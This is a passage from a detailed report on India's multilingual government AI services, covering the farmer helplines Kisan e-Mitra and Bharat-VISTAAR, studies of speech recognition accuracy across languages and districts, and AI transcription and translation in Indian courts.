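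The government has a good case for sharing this technology, partly because sharing helps it reach more people. Few companies would expect to make money from a speech recogniser for Bodo, which has about 1.5 million speakers, and a district health office could not build one. Once Bhashini has a working recogniser, any public body can use it. Amitabh Nag, who heads the Bhashini division, said the procurement agreement would ensure "that language is no longer a barrier to participation".

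The government budgeted 1.5 billion rupees for Bharat-VISTAAR in 2026–27. NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026) puts the number of land-owning farmers at about 110 million, so the budget is less than 14 rupees per farmer. Hiring enough agriculture graduates to answer the phones day and night in every language would almost certainly cost far more.

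A shared platform also gives engineers one place to fix faults. If a translation model confuses the names of two pesticides, Bhashini can correct it once for every service that uses the model. If 30 ministries ran separate systems, some would probably never hear of the problem. But a fault in a shared model also affects every service that uses it. If the speech recogniser gets a farmer's words wrong on a helpline, the farmer may have the same problem at a hospital.

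### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

If a farmer in Odisha asks Kisan e-Mitra aloud, in Odia, why her latest payment has not arrived, the software transcribes her question and translates it, probably into English.

Next, the system has to work out what the farmer wants. Wadhwani AI's *Empowering Millions of Indian Farmers with Instant AI Chatbot Support* explains that the chatbot sorts questions into 49 categories, retrieves the relevant information and uses a large language model to help answer. Wadhwani AI, a non-profit, built this part for the agriculture ministry. Staff wrote templates for the replies in advance, and the software fills in details from the farmer's record. She then hears the reply in Odia.

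The templates are a sensible precaution because they can only report what the database contains, while a chatbot that composed every answer freely might invent a payment date. But templates do not help if the software selects the wrong one. If it mistakes a question about a missing payment for one about registration, the farmer gets a correct explanation of how to register and may conclude that she was never registered.

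### How small errors add up

If speech recognition, translation and finding the answer are each right 95% of the time in one language, all three are right in about 86% of calls (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). In a language where each step is right 85% of the time, the figure is about 61%. A gap of 10 percentage points at each step therefore becomes a gap of about 24 points in the service. If translating the answer back and synthesising speech are included at the same rates, the figures fall to about 77% and 44%.

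These percentages are illustrative. An agency cannot take them directly from measured speech error rates, because a transcript may keep its meaning despite several wrong words or lose it through just one.

The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently, so that a call the recogniser gets right is no more likely than any other to be translated correctly. This is probably not true of real calls, because a dialect word that is rare in the recordings is likely to be rare in the translated sentences too, and the same callers' calls then tend to fail at both steps. When the same calls fail at several steps, fewer calls fail overall. With three steps that are each 85% accurate, as many as 85% of calls could go right if the same calls fail at every step, or as few as 55% if no call fails at more than one.

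Overlapping failures therefore improve the average, but they are worse for fairness. If errors were random, a caller who got a useless answer could ask again. With a 61% success rate per attempt, about 85% of callers would get a useful answer within two tries. But if the system fails because of the way a woman speaks, it will probably fail again when she repeats herself, and again the next month. An average of 85% could mean either that everyone has an occasional bad call or that about one farmer in seven can never use the service.

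An agency cannot use separate test scores for each model to tell which of these is true. Developers usually test translation on clean written sentences, not on faulty transcripts of noisy phone calls. The agency has to run real recordings through the whole system and ask people who speak the language whether the answers were right.

### Kisan e-Mitra

The agriculture ministry launched Kisan e-Mitra in September 2023 to answer questions about PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays 6,000 rupees a year to more than 90 million farmers. Local officials had been handling these questions by hand and had fallen behind. The chatbot now also covers other schemes, including crop insurance and farm credit. By December 2025 it had answered more than 9.3 million queries in 11 languages, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026).

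This is a lot of use, and some of it must have saved farmers a trip to an office. But the figure does not show how many answers were right. The Press Information Bureau writes that the chatbot "successfully responded" to the queries, without saying what counts as success. In its own figures for 2024, Wadhwani AI counted either a single exchange or a series of exchanges within a certain time as one query. By that definition, a farmer who rephrases a question four times and gives up may count as one answered query. Farmers can also click on a frequently asked question instead of speaking or typing, so the total does not show how often they used the speech recogniser.

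It is also unclear whether use is falling. Wadhwani AI reported about 13,000 queries a day in 2024, while the government's figure for late 2025 was just over 8,000. Farmers may have lost interest, the ministry may have fixed whatever was causing so many questions about payments, or the two organisations may have counted differently.

The 11 languages are English, Hindi, Bengali, Telugu, Marathi, Tamil, Odia, Malayalam, Gujarati, Punjabi and Kannada. The choice mostly follows the number of speakers, except that it leaves out Urdu, which has more speakers in India than Kannada, Odia, Malayalam or Punjabi. An Urdu speaker can probably ask a question aloud in Hindi, because the two languages are so similar in everyday speech. But Hindi uses a different script, so they may be unable to read the reply.

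Translation technology is probably not the reason for the gaps, because Kisan e-Mitra uses IndicTrans2, a model that researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras built to cover all 22 scheduled languages. For each language, a ministry still has to find a good speech recogniser and a natural-sounding voice, check the templates, and pay people to test the result. This work takes money and time, so someone has to decide which speakers get the service first.

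### Bharat-VISTAAR's missing languages

Bharat-VISTAAR, a larger project, opened on February 17, 2026. It offers crop advice, weather forecasts, market prices, pest alerts and information about government schemes. Farmers can use a website, an app or a chatbot, or call 155261 from any phone to talk to a voice assistant called Bharati. They can also check whether a benefit has been paid and register a complaint about PM-KISAN, according to ChiniMandi's *‘Bharat-VISTAAR’ launched*.

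The service began in only Hindi and English, although the government described it as multilingual. The government promised four more languages within three months and another five within six, according to Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers* (2026). The first four were due in mid-May, and Firstpost's *AI in farming* (2026) named them as Tamil, Bengali, Assamese and Kannada. On June 29, NITI Aayog still listed only Hindi and English, with other languages "planned".

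There is no public evidence that any of the nine languages has been added since. IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) covers a minister's reply to Parliament in August. It reports that the service had grown from 10 schemes to 18 but mentions no new language. In October the Ministry of Cooperation was promoting the voice assistant to farmers, according to Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026). The agriculture ministry may have added a language without much publicity, although that would be odd for a feature it had announced in advance.

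| Language | Kisan e-Mitra | Bharat-VISTAAR, as of June 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, English | Yes | Yes |
| Marathi | Yes | Only through Maharashtra's own system |
| Gujarati | Yes | Only through the Amul dairy cooperative's system |
| Tamil, Bengali, Kannada | Yes | Promised for mid-May 2026 |
| Assamese | No | Promised for mid-May 2026 |
| Telugu, Odia, Malayalam, Punjabi | Yes | No date given by name |
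| Urdu, Maithili and nine other scheduled languages | No | No date given by name |

A Tamil farmer could ask the older chatbot about her PM-KISAN payment but could not ask the newer one about her crop. This difference may be justified, because Kisan e-Mitra's questions fall into a few dozen categories, whereas crop advice involves thousands of names for pests, seeds and chemicals, many of them local. A wrong pesticide dose can also do more damage than a wrong explanation of a form. If the ministry delayed Tamil because the answers were not yet good enough, it was right. But it has not published any standard that a language must meet before launch, so nobody outside the ministry can tell whether it delayed Tamil out of caution or because it gave the language low priority.

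### Who should come first

The order in which a ministry adds languages determines how long each group of speakers waits for the service. Starting with Hindi reaches the most people soonest, and it would be hard to argue for starting with any other language. The inclusion of English is more surprising, because only about 260,000 people named it as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, and few of them can be farmers. It was probably included because it took almost no extra work, as large language models already perform well in English.

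After Hindi, the languages were not added strictly in order of number of speakers. Telugu has more speakers than Tamil, Kannada or Assamese but was not among the first four. Officials told the press that the new languages would arrive along with connected state schemes, which suggests that the order partly depended on which state governments had their data ready. If so, a farmer waits longer because her state's IT department is slow, and she has no influence over it.

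A ministry could instead begin with farmers who have no other source of advice in a language they understand. The Kisan Call Centres, an older government phone service, come closer to doing this. Graduates in agriculture and related subjects answer the calls in the local language, according to an answer in the Parliament of India. A June 2022 list of the languages, also in parliamentary records, includes Mizo, Khasi, Garo, Nagamese and Adi. None of these is a scheduled language, and neither chatbot supports any of them. But the Raipur call centre listed only Hindi for Chhattisgarh. A graduate who grew up near Raipur will probably understand a caller who speaks Chhattisgarhi, but a speech recogniser trained on standard Hindi may not transcribe the caller correctly.

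The call centres make the chatbots' gaps less serious, as long as the government keeps the centres staffed. If the government cut them back because Bharat-VISTAAR handles most calls more cheaply, the savings would come from Hindi calls, but Khasi and Mizo speakers would bear the loss.

Waiting for a service in their own language can harm farmers. Lohith Reddy, a flower grower in Bengaluru, told The Better India that many farmers in South India understand only their local language. When advice comes in English or Hindi, they often have to wait for someone to explain it, which can be too late if the problem is a pest. An official in Gujarat told The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture* that the state would promote the platform widely only once it worked in Gujarati. Until then few people there will use it, and the low numbers could be mistaken for a lack of interest and prolong the delay.

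The early users also influence what the government does next. A source quoted by Firstpost said that farmers' feedback would help set policy and research priorities. Feedback from a service in Hindi and English will mostly concern the crops and problems of northern and central India. The ministry will hear less about the different pests that rice growers in Tamil Nadu face.

The promised timetable might also matter in court. If someone brought a claim based on *Nitisha*, a ministry that had promised nine languages within six months would struggle to argue that it could not reasonably have provided them.

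### What the usage figures leave out

There are no published figures on accuracy, complaints or usage by language for either service. In the August reply, the minister said that Bharat-VISTAAR had served more than 300,000 farmers and handled over 7.2 million queries. NITI Aayog's page lists "140M+ farmers connected" under the heading of impact. The larger figure seems to be the number of farmers the platform is meant for.

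Even the official figures are puzzling, since they work out to about 24 queries per farmer in six months. Perhaps farmers check the weather every few days, or perhaps the system cannot identify most callers and counts only those who give their details. The 300,000 farmers counted are less than 0.3% of the country's land-owning farmers.

Query totals for each language would help, but they could mislead. For example, if 900 Hindi speakers each asked one question and got an answer, while 300 Odia speakers each asked the same question three times and gave up, both languages would record 900 queries. The ministry would also need to know how often callers repeat a question or hang up, and to have Odia speakers check a sample of the answers.

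The minister also told Parliament that the government had not specifically assessed what AI had done for farming. Tech Observer reports periodic security audits of Bharat-VISTAAR but does not mention any check of its answers. The ministry has, however, followed up with farmers on another AI service. In 2025 it sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival by text message to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, in five regional languages. Surveys afterwards found that between 31% and 52% of farmers had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. But the surveys covered Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, where Hindi is the official language, so they could not show whether the messages worked as well in the other languages.

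### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose Bharati tells a cotton grower to use ten times the recommended dose of a pesticide, and he loses his crop. The Indian Council of Agricultural Research had published the correct dose, but a translation model garbled the number. The model's developers never claimed it was suitable for pesticide instructions. Bhashini supplied it as one of several hundred models, a contractor connected it to the helpline, and the ministry advertised the phone number. Each of them could argue, with some justification, that someone else made the mistake.

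Wadhwani AI's account of Kisan e-Mitra lists Bhashini, the EkStep Foundation, the government's National Informatics Centre and the consultancy Samagra as partners, and Google's charitable arm as a supporter. Bharat-VISTAAR is more decentralised. According to Vikaspedia's *Bharat-VISTAAR*, it links central and state databases instead of gathering the data in one place, and lets private developers build their own apps on it. The Secretariat reports that it is unclear who would be accountable if farmers lost money after following Bharat-VISTAAR's advice.

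The cotton grower has little legal recourse. The helpline is free, so consumer law probably does not apply, and no official has refused him anything. He could sue the government for negligence, but he would have to prove what the assistant told him, and he probably did not record the call.

The ministry should answer to the farmer. It chose the components, put its name on the service and decided the service was ready, and it is the only participant most callers have heard of. It can recover costs from a contractor if the contract allows, but to do so it needs to keep the recording, the transcript and each translation long enough to find out which step failed, and record which version of each model was running. Farmers can report a missing PM-KISAN payment to Bharati, but the ministry also needs to give them a way to complain without the assistant, in case Bharati cannot process their speech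 correctly.

Bhashini has a responsibility of its own, because no single agency can tell that a fault affects all of them. The agriculture ministry might notice that some Odia calls fail, and a hospital might notice a few odd transcripts, but neither would have reason to suspect that the same speech recogniser caused both. Bhashini could find the pattern if both reported their errors to it by language and district. The 2026 agreements with the procurement portal and NITI Aayog, as IANS describes them, provide for better models and more recordings but do not mention such reporting.

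## How well speech recognition works across districts and groups

Neither Bhashini nor the ministries that use it publish error rates by language and district, but four studies tested speech recognisers on Indian speakers between December 2025 and September 2026. The two largest found that accuracy depends much more on where people live and which language they speak than on their gender. The exact size of the gaps is harder to determine, partly because the usual way of counting mistakes works badly in Indian languages.

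### Counting the errors

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. The formula is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of substitutions, D of deletions, I of insertions and N of words spoken.

Suppose a caller says "My pension has not come since last March" and the software writes "My pension has come since the last match". The software has left out "not", added "the" and replaced "March" with "match". Three errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate of 37.5%. Because added words count as errors, software that invents long stretches of speech can score above 100%.

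The formula gives these three errors equal weight, even though the extra "the" is harmless and the missing "not" turns a complaint into a report that the pension has arrived.

The result also depends on the reference, the human transcript that testers treat as correct. Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) gives an example in English. If the reference for a 13-word sentence contains "organise", "travelling", "email", "programme" and "favourite", a recogniser that writes "organize", "traveling", "e-mail", "program" and "favorite" has an error rate of 38%, even though it recognised every word correctly. This happens all the time in Indian languages, because people write English words such as "doctor" in Latin letters or in the local script, join or split compound words, and write numbers as words or digits.

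In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) measured how much human transcripts of the same speech differ in all 22 scheduled languages. Experienced transcribers corrected a recogniser's output, keeping any spelling they found acceptable, and the researchers compared the results with the original human transcripts. The two versions differed by 20.4% on average, partly because of spelling and partly because people make mistakes or hear unclear passages differently.

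One study accepted several spellings of each word when scoring speech recognisers. A large language model suggested alternatives, native speakers added or removed some, and a recogniser got credit for matching any that remained. This reduced the best system's error rate by 6.3 percentage points on average. Across all the systems tested, the average drop was 14.4 points in Tamil but only 5.3 in Marathi, so a test that accepts only one spelling makes recognition in Tamil look worse, relative to Marathi, than it is.

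### Voice of India

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for 14 recognisers, all scored with this more tolerant method. The test contains 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people in 15 languages, all scheduled except Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. The researchers work at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and at Josh Talks, a company with a large online community.

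Pairs of paid contributors talked over the phone about everyday topics, without a script, and many used cheap phones with poor connections. The team grouped districts with similar speech into 139 clusters and took recordings from each in proportion to its population in the 2011 census. The team keeps most of the recordings private so developers can't train on them.

Scores on public tests can be misleading. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 18.6% on the Tamil part of FLEURS, a public test in which people read sentences aloud, but 64.2% on Tamil in Voice of India. Sarvam Audio's error rate was 14.2% on both. Some of the increase in OpenAI's error rate must come from the harder recordings in Voice of India, but Sarvam's system was tested on the same recordings.

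The table gives error rates in per cent for five of the 14 systems. A dash means the researchers did not test the system in that language.

| System | Hindi | Urdu | Tamil | Malayalam | Chhattisgarhi | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0 | 7.0 | 14.2 | 18.9 | 17.6 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 6.0 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 21.7 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 25.6 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8 | – | 19.3 | 28.2 | 32.9 | 36.0 | – |
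| IndicConformer (AI4Bharat) | 8.2 | 8.1 | 19.9 | 26.0 | 31.6 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 33.9 | 35.4 | 64.2 | 97.0 | 45.2 | 49.0 | 60.4 |

Sarvam Audio was the best system overall, but it made about five times as many errors in Maithili as in Hindi. Bhogale and colleagues mention a 20% error rate as a common threshold for practical use, and no system stayed below it in every language.

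An agency that chose a system by its Hindi score could easily pick one that works badly for Bhojpuri speakers. Gemini 3 Pro and Amazon Transcribe are less than a point apart in Hindi, but Amazon Transcribe made almost twice as many errors as Gemini in Bhojpuri. When a system had no setting for Bhojpuri or Chhattisgarhi, the researchers described the dialect in a written prompt or, failing that, told the system to expect Hindi, following the census, which classifies both as Hindi. A ministry would probably do the same.

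The absolute error rates need some caution because the team preferred clips with rare words, which makes the test harder than ordinary conversation. The team also discarded the worst recordings and used software to remove clips that seemed to be in the wrong language. The software may have removed some Bhojpuri clips that it misidentified as Hindi, or the reverse.

### Large gaps by place, small ones by income

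Bhogale and colleagues also averaged the results of four systems for each district. The averages ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat in Kerala. They were below 10% across most of the Hindi belt but much higher in northern Bihar, Kerala and the interior of Karnataka.

Much of this spread probably comes from differences between languages. People in Nainital mostly speak Hindi and people in Kerala speak Malayalam, so the comparison does not show whether two Malayalam speakers from different districts would get equally good transcripts.

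The results for migrants are more worrying. Error rates for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu were 55% to 65%, about three times the best systems' average for the language. The paper does not explain why, but migrants may mix in Tamil words or call from noisy building sites. These errors matter because workers who have moved to another state are more likely than most to need help by phone with a ration card or unpaid wages.

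By contrast, the gaps by income were small, and systems made slightly more errors for people with higher incomes, perhaps because they mix more English into their speech. Systems also did slightly better on women's speech than on men's. The paper puts this difference at 3.1% to 4.3% and calls it small in one passage and a "critical" weakness in another, while Josh Talks describes a penalty of 19% to 21% for men. These figures may be compatible, because if women's error rate is about 16% to 20%, an extra three or four percentage points means about a fifth more errors for men. This gap is worth fixing, but it is much smaller than the fivefold difference between Hindi and Maithili.

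Place may well matter more than income, because a recogniser can pick up income only from speech, and a shopkeeper and a labourer from the same town may sound quite similar. But the recruitment method makes the income result less convincing. Josh Talks recruited speakers online through its own community, and they had to pass a language screening and record themselves over the internet. Hardly anyone without a smartphone could have taken part, and people who cannot read would probably have found it difficult. The study therefore compares richer and poorer internet users, and leaves out people such as an elderly widow who borrows her son's phone to ask about her pension.

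The same problem affects the gender result, since women who don't have their own phones are missing too. It is less of a threat to the finding about place, because the people left out are likely to have less schooling and speak less standard forms of their language. Including them would probably widen the gaps between districts.

A more serious problem for the district figures is that some samples are very small. The data include 7,833 Telugu speakers from 43 districts, but only 390 Bhojpuri speakers from 99 districts and 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers from 67, an average of four or five people per district. The figure for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu must come from few people, so it is a good reason to test migrants properly but not a reliable estimate of how badly the systems serve them.

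### Two districts, one language

*Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of place. It tests ten systems in all 22 scheduled languages, using 43 hours of recordings from 5,099 people in 356 districts, who were recruited to vary in age, gender, education and occupation. It also uses 56 hours of audio from internet videos, selected because the clips had background noise or because three recognisers transcribed them differently.

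The best systems had average error rates of 10% to 15% on the field recordings and 27% to 34% on the videos. Amazon's rate rose from 12.2% to 36.8%, and OpenAI's from 35.8% to 89.0%. The team deliberately picked difficult clips, including choirs and chanted mantras, so the video rates are not typical of phone calls. They are more useful for identifying which systems lose the most accuracy in noise.

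The team used one system, IndicConformer, for the district figures. Its error rate was 54.9% in Koppal, 52.2% in Gadag and 47.6% in Dharwad, three neighbouring districts in northern Karnataka. It was 18.2% in Hassan, in the south of the state. Kannada is the main language in all four districts. The researchers suggest that contact with Urdu and Marathi has changed the northern dialects. In Bihar, the rate was 14.2% in Gaya but about 35% in Araria and Begusarai.

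These samples are small as well. The 209 Kannada speakers in the field recordings came from 22 districts, so each district has about ten speakers and six minutes of speech. A few noisy recordings could greatly raise one district's error rate. Chance is less likely to explain high rates in three neighbouring districts, although the same team might have recorded all three in poor conditions. Voice of India also found high error rates in interior Karnataka, using different speakers. The gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

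*Vimarsha* also gives some evidence on differences by schooling, which Voice of India did not report. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was more than five points higher for people who had never been to school than for graduates. The other systems tested largely lacked this gap. IndicConformer's results varied by less than two points across age groups, genders and types of area. Developers can therefore avoid at least some of these gaps, and an agency that finds one may be able to fix it by changing systems.

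How people spoke affected error rates more than who they were. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 22% when people read aloud and nearly 39% in conversation. When people spoke very slowly, at no more than two characters a second, even IndicConformer got 67.4% of the words wrong. Some people with a speech disability talk this slowly, so disability law could apply.

### Patients and their doctors

In *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (December 2025), Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues tested eight speech recognition systems on 162 recordings of psychiatric interviews at a public teaching hospital that treats poorer patients free of charge. Staff had recorded 110 patients and seven doctors or therapists on ordinary Android phones in wards and consulting rooms.

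Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with error rates of 14% in Indian English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada. Google's dedicated speech service had error rates of 75%, 86% and 95%, mostly because it left words out. The researchers accepted only one reference transcript, so some of these errors, especially in Kannada, are probably different spellings.

The comparison between groups of speakers covered only one system, Sarvam's Saarika 2.5. Its median error rate was 57% for patients and 50% for doctors, and it was higher for patients in all three languages. Patients gave short, broken answers and may have sat further from the phone, which could explain some of the gap. With only seven doctors in the sample, a few clear speakers could also account for much of it. The gap still matters in a psychiatric interview, where what the patient says is the main evidence for a diagnosis.

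The system's error rate was 43% for patients without a degree and 38% for graduates. Part of this gap comes from language, because English-speaking patients were more likely to be graduates and the system worked best in English. The gap was only about two points among Hindi speakers, and it was slightly reversed among English speakers. But it was still more than five points among Kannada speakers, so language does not explain all of it.

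The gender results are unreliable. The study reports a higher median error rate in Hindi for women (56%) than for men (47%). But when it separates patients from doctors, women have the lower rate in both groups, at 55% for patients and 45% for doctors. The median for all women must lie between the medians for female patients and female doctors, and 56% doesn't, so these figures can't all describe the same recordings.

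### Dialects that come out as Hindi

*Dialect Matters*, a January 2026 study from the University of Notre Dame, covered many of the languages that the other tests leave out. The researchers ran an older Hindi recogniser on VAANI project recordings of 30 languages and dialects written in the Devanagari script, with up to an hour of speech in each. The error rate was 50% in Hindi, 70% in Maithili, 73% in Bhojpuri, 76% in Chhattisgarhi and 94% in Bhili. Newer systems do much better, but the languages may well rank in a similar order for any recogniser trained mainly on Hindi.

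Errors in transcribing Garhwali, a language of the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand, help explain why such failures are hard to notice. Of the non-Hindi words in the recordings, the Hindi recogniser got only 4% right and turned 37% into real Hindi words. A clerk who reads the transcript will see ordinary Hindi and have no reason to suspect a mistake. A model the researchers trained on Garhwali got 35% of these words right but still turned 23% into Hindi.

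The study also has encouraging evidence that improving recognition of a dialect may not take much data. For Thethi, a dialect of the Bihari group, a model trained only on 16 hours of smaller dialects had an error rate of 35%, against 41% for one trained on 51 hours of speech that included Bhojpuri and Maithili. In a similar test on Haryanvi, the error rate was 51% after training on less than two hours of dialect speech and 93% after training on 102 hours of mostly Hindi speech. The Haryanvi result looks too good, because the model trained on 102 hours made more character errors than there were characters in the reference, which suggests that its training had gone wrong. The link between training on dialects and doing well on new dialects was statistically significant but weak. Even so, an agency that wants to serve a dialect should probably pay for a few hours of it before buying more Hindi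 speech.

### Who ran the tests

Several people who wrote these tests have an interest in the results. *Voice of India* has 14 authors, ten of whom work at Josh Talks, which also evaluates systems on the private recordings on request. *Vimarsha* has six authors. Two work at Sarvam, which sells two of the systems tested, and the other four work at IIT Madras, where the AI4Bharat laboratory made IndicConformer, the system that came first. The paper that introduced the tolerant scoring method also has an author who works at Sarvam. Sarvam's two founders used to work with AI4Bharat, according to DQ India's *Sarvam AI launches audio model for 22 Indian languages*.

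A test can also favour a system in less obvious ways. The field recordings for *Vimarsha* follow the same procedure as an earlier AI4Bharat dataset, so they probably resemble the speech AI4Bharat used to train its own model, IndicConformer. In Voice of India, which used recordings from elsewhere, IndicConformer was well behind Sarvam Audio in most languages. The Voice of India team used Gemini 3 Flash, one of the systems it tested, to suggest acceptable spellings. It also reconsidered a transcript when at least four of the eight best systems agreed on a different wording, and sent doubtful cases to human reviewers. This can correct a transcriber's mistake, but it might also accept an error that most systems share, such as writing a Hindi word in place of a Bhojpuri one.

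These interests give good reason to distrust small differences in the rankings. Kumar and colleagues, who list no company affiliations, found that Saarika 2.5 made twice as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro in Hindi, whereas in Voice of India it was almost level with the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But the interests are a poor explanation for the gaps between languages and districts, because Sarvam and AI4Bharat would look better if their systems worked equally well everywhere.

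### Newer and better scores

Recognisers have improved since April. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* reported that Bodhan AI, a centre at IIT Madras, launched new speech and translation models with AI4Bharat in September 2026. Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core* lists error rates on Voice of India of 3.5% for Hindi, 11.3% for Maithili and 13.3% for Bhojpuri. The Maithili figure does not necessarily mean that errors in that language have more than halved in five months.

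Much of that drop probably comes from changes to the test. IndicConformer's error rate in Maithili was 24.7% in April, but it is 15.4% in the table in Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026). Unless AI4Bharat changed the model in the meantime, different scoring or transcripts account for about nine of the 13 points of apparent progress. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate in Hindi also varies, from 4.7% in the Josh Talks table to 6.0% in the April paper and 9.3% in Bodhan AI's table. An agency should compare systems only within a single table. By Bodhan AI's own figures, the new model still makes more than three times as many errors in Maithili as in Hindi.

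The new model can detect which language someone is speaking, but Bodhan AI advises against relying on this for Bhojpuri, Maithili and Urdu because the model too often identifies them as Hindi. Voice of India specified the language wherever a system allowed it, so a helpline that detects the language automatically could do much worse in Maithili than its recogniser's score suggests. Asking callers to press a key for their language would avoid much of this problem, if the menu includes Maithili.

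### What a ministry should ask for

A low average error rate for Hindi can hide much higher rates for some of the mother tongues that the census groups under it. An agency might use Sarvam Audio for everyone who named Hindi, Bhojpuri or Chhattisgarhi as their mother tongue in the census. If everyone spoke to it equally often, the April error rates would average about 7.6%, but the rate for the 50 million Bhojpuri speakers would be 20.9%.

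As with the farmers' helplines, an average can hide people whom the system fails every time. If three-quarters of callers have an error rate of 5% and the rest have 65%, the average is 20%. A ministry should ask for the share of speakers whose error rate is above a limit, such as 30%, as well as the average.

A pension office also needs to know which words the system gets wrong, so it needs separate error rates for names, amounts, dates and negations. Josh Talks found that Microsoft's recogniser left out 6% of words such as "not", compared with 1% for the best system. In one Hindi clip, this reversed the meaning of a speaker's statement that people could not give something even a little attention. The software also wrote clock times in more than 3,200 clips where nobody had mentioned one. For example, it turned the Bengali for "two calls" into "2:00". When people named their language as Chhattisgarhi,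 it sometimes wrote "36", because the name begins with the Hindi word for that number.

Some errors matter in one service but not in another. Josh Talks reports that ElevenLabs' recogniser wrote about 7% of Urdu clips in the Hindi script, and that these clips accounted for more than half of its word errors in Urdu. It had mostly recognised the words correctly, and converting the script removed most of the errors. A translation system might be able to process the Hindi script, but someone who reads only the Urdu script could not check the transcript.

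The best test would run the agency's own recorded calls through the whole service, with the callers' consent. Those recordings will not include callers who gave up long ago. The agency could find some of them at ration shops and pension offices and ask them to try the helpline on their usual phone. It should record each person's home language, district, age, gender and schooling, and, if they agree, their caste and any disability, so that it can check how well the service works for combined groups such as older women who speak Bhojpuri.

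A test of speech recognition also needs enough people in each group. If, for example, individual error rates typically vary by about 15 points around the average, a sample of four people gives a margin of error of at least 15 points either way, while a sample of 100 gives a margin of about three. Testing 100 people in every district and language would be expensive, so an agency could begin with places where earlier tests found problems and combine neighbouring districts with similar speech.

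An agency can get some of this from outside. In August 2026, AI4Bharat and Josh Talks expanded Voice of India to cover chatbots, document processing and safety, to inform deployment decisions, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). A ministry that uses it should still have someone with no stake in any of the systems check a sample of the transcripts. Bhashini could start sooner because it helped fund *Vimarsha*, whose figures for Koppal and Gadag already justify sending a team there with more phones and more time.

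## Automatic records of courts and village assemblies

Indian courts now use AI to translate judgments and transcribe testimony, and more than 100,000 village councils have signed up for a government tool that drafts their meeting minutes. When software mishears a witness in court or a speaker at a village assembly, the mistake can become the official account of what that person said. In both cases an official can correct the text before it becomes final, but this protects people only if the official has the time to find mistakes and a reason to correct them.

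### Judgments in translation

The Supreme Court writes its judgments in English, which many of the people they affect cannot read. Since 2019 it has used translation software called SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software; *vidhik anuvaad* is Hindi for "legal translation"). The software writes a draft and court translators revise it. SUVAS began with nine languages, and *Bench and Bot* (Jhalnia, 2025) still gives that number, but the Court now publishes translations in 18. High Courts are translating their judgments too. LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026) reports that the court had put 100,000 judgments online in Hindi, free of charge, by October 2026.

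In a speech in September 2026, Supreme Court Justice K. V. Viswanathan recalled looking up the Hindi version of the first judgment he delivered at the Court. The original began with "leave granted", which means that the Court has agreed to hear a full appeal. The Hindi said "chutti swikriti", which means that a holiday has been approved. Thyagarajan and Joshi (2026), in *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’*, do not say which software produced the translation, so the error may not have come from SUVAS.

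That mistake is fairly harmless because any Hindi reader can see that something has gone wrong. A translation that turns "shall" into "may" is harder to notice because it still reads naturally. If a court orders a tenant to leave within 60 days, she might conclude from the translation that she has a choice, and miss the deadline for an appeal. The English text remains authoritative, so the error would not change her legal position. A lawyer could find it by comparing the two versions, but people who can afford a lawyer have less need of the translation.

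If the average Allahabad judgment ran to five pages and a translator could check 30 pages a day, revising the draft translations of 100,000 judgments would take one person about 67 working years. A team of 20 could do it in a little over three years. A court with fewer translators could first check the orders and deadlines in each judgment, where a mistranslation would do the most harm.

### Speech recognition in the courtroom

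A witness's testimony, or deposition, has no authoritative original in another language. Once the judge signs the transcript, it is the record.

Adalat AI, a non-profit founded by lawyer Utkarsh Saxena and AI researcher Arghya Bhattacharya, makes speech recognition software for courts. In August 2026 it said that more than 6,000 courtrooms in 11 states were using its technology, according to Bar & Bench's *Legal-tech nonprofit Adalat AI joins Y Combinator*. Saxena had earlier put the number at 4,000, or one-fifth of all district courts, in Lokmat Times' *Adalat.ai highlights AI-driven solutions in tackling court backlogs at Carnegie technology summit*. If that share was right, the software has now reached nearly a third of them. Kerala's district courts have had to use it for witness depositions since November 1, 2025. The central government has developed its own tool, Digital Courts 2.1,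 which judges can use to dictate orders and judgments (IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026)).

Fewer than 10% of courtrooms have a skilled stenographer, according to ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing*. A judge in Patna told the outlet that he used to write out depositions by hand in Hindi, although he had trained mostly in English. Another judge phoned him several times a day to ask what was in a deposition. With Adalat AI, the Patna judge went from finishing four cases a day to eight. Saxena says that courts can now record six to eight "164 statements" a day instead of two. A magistrate takes these statements from a witness or victim during the police investigation, and they are named after a section of the old criminal procedure code.

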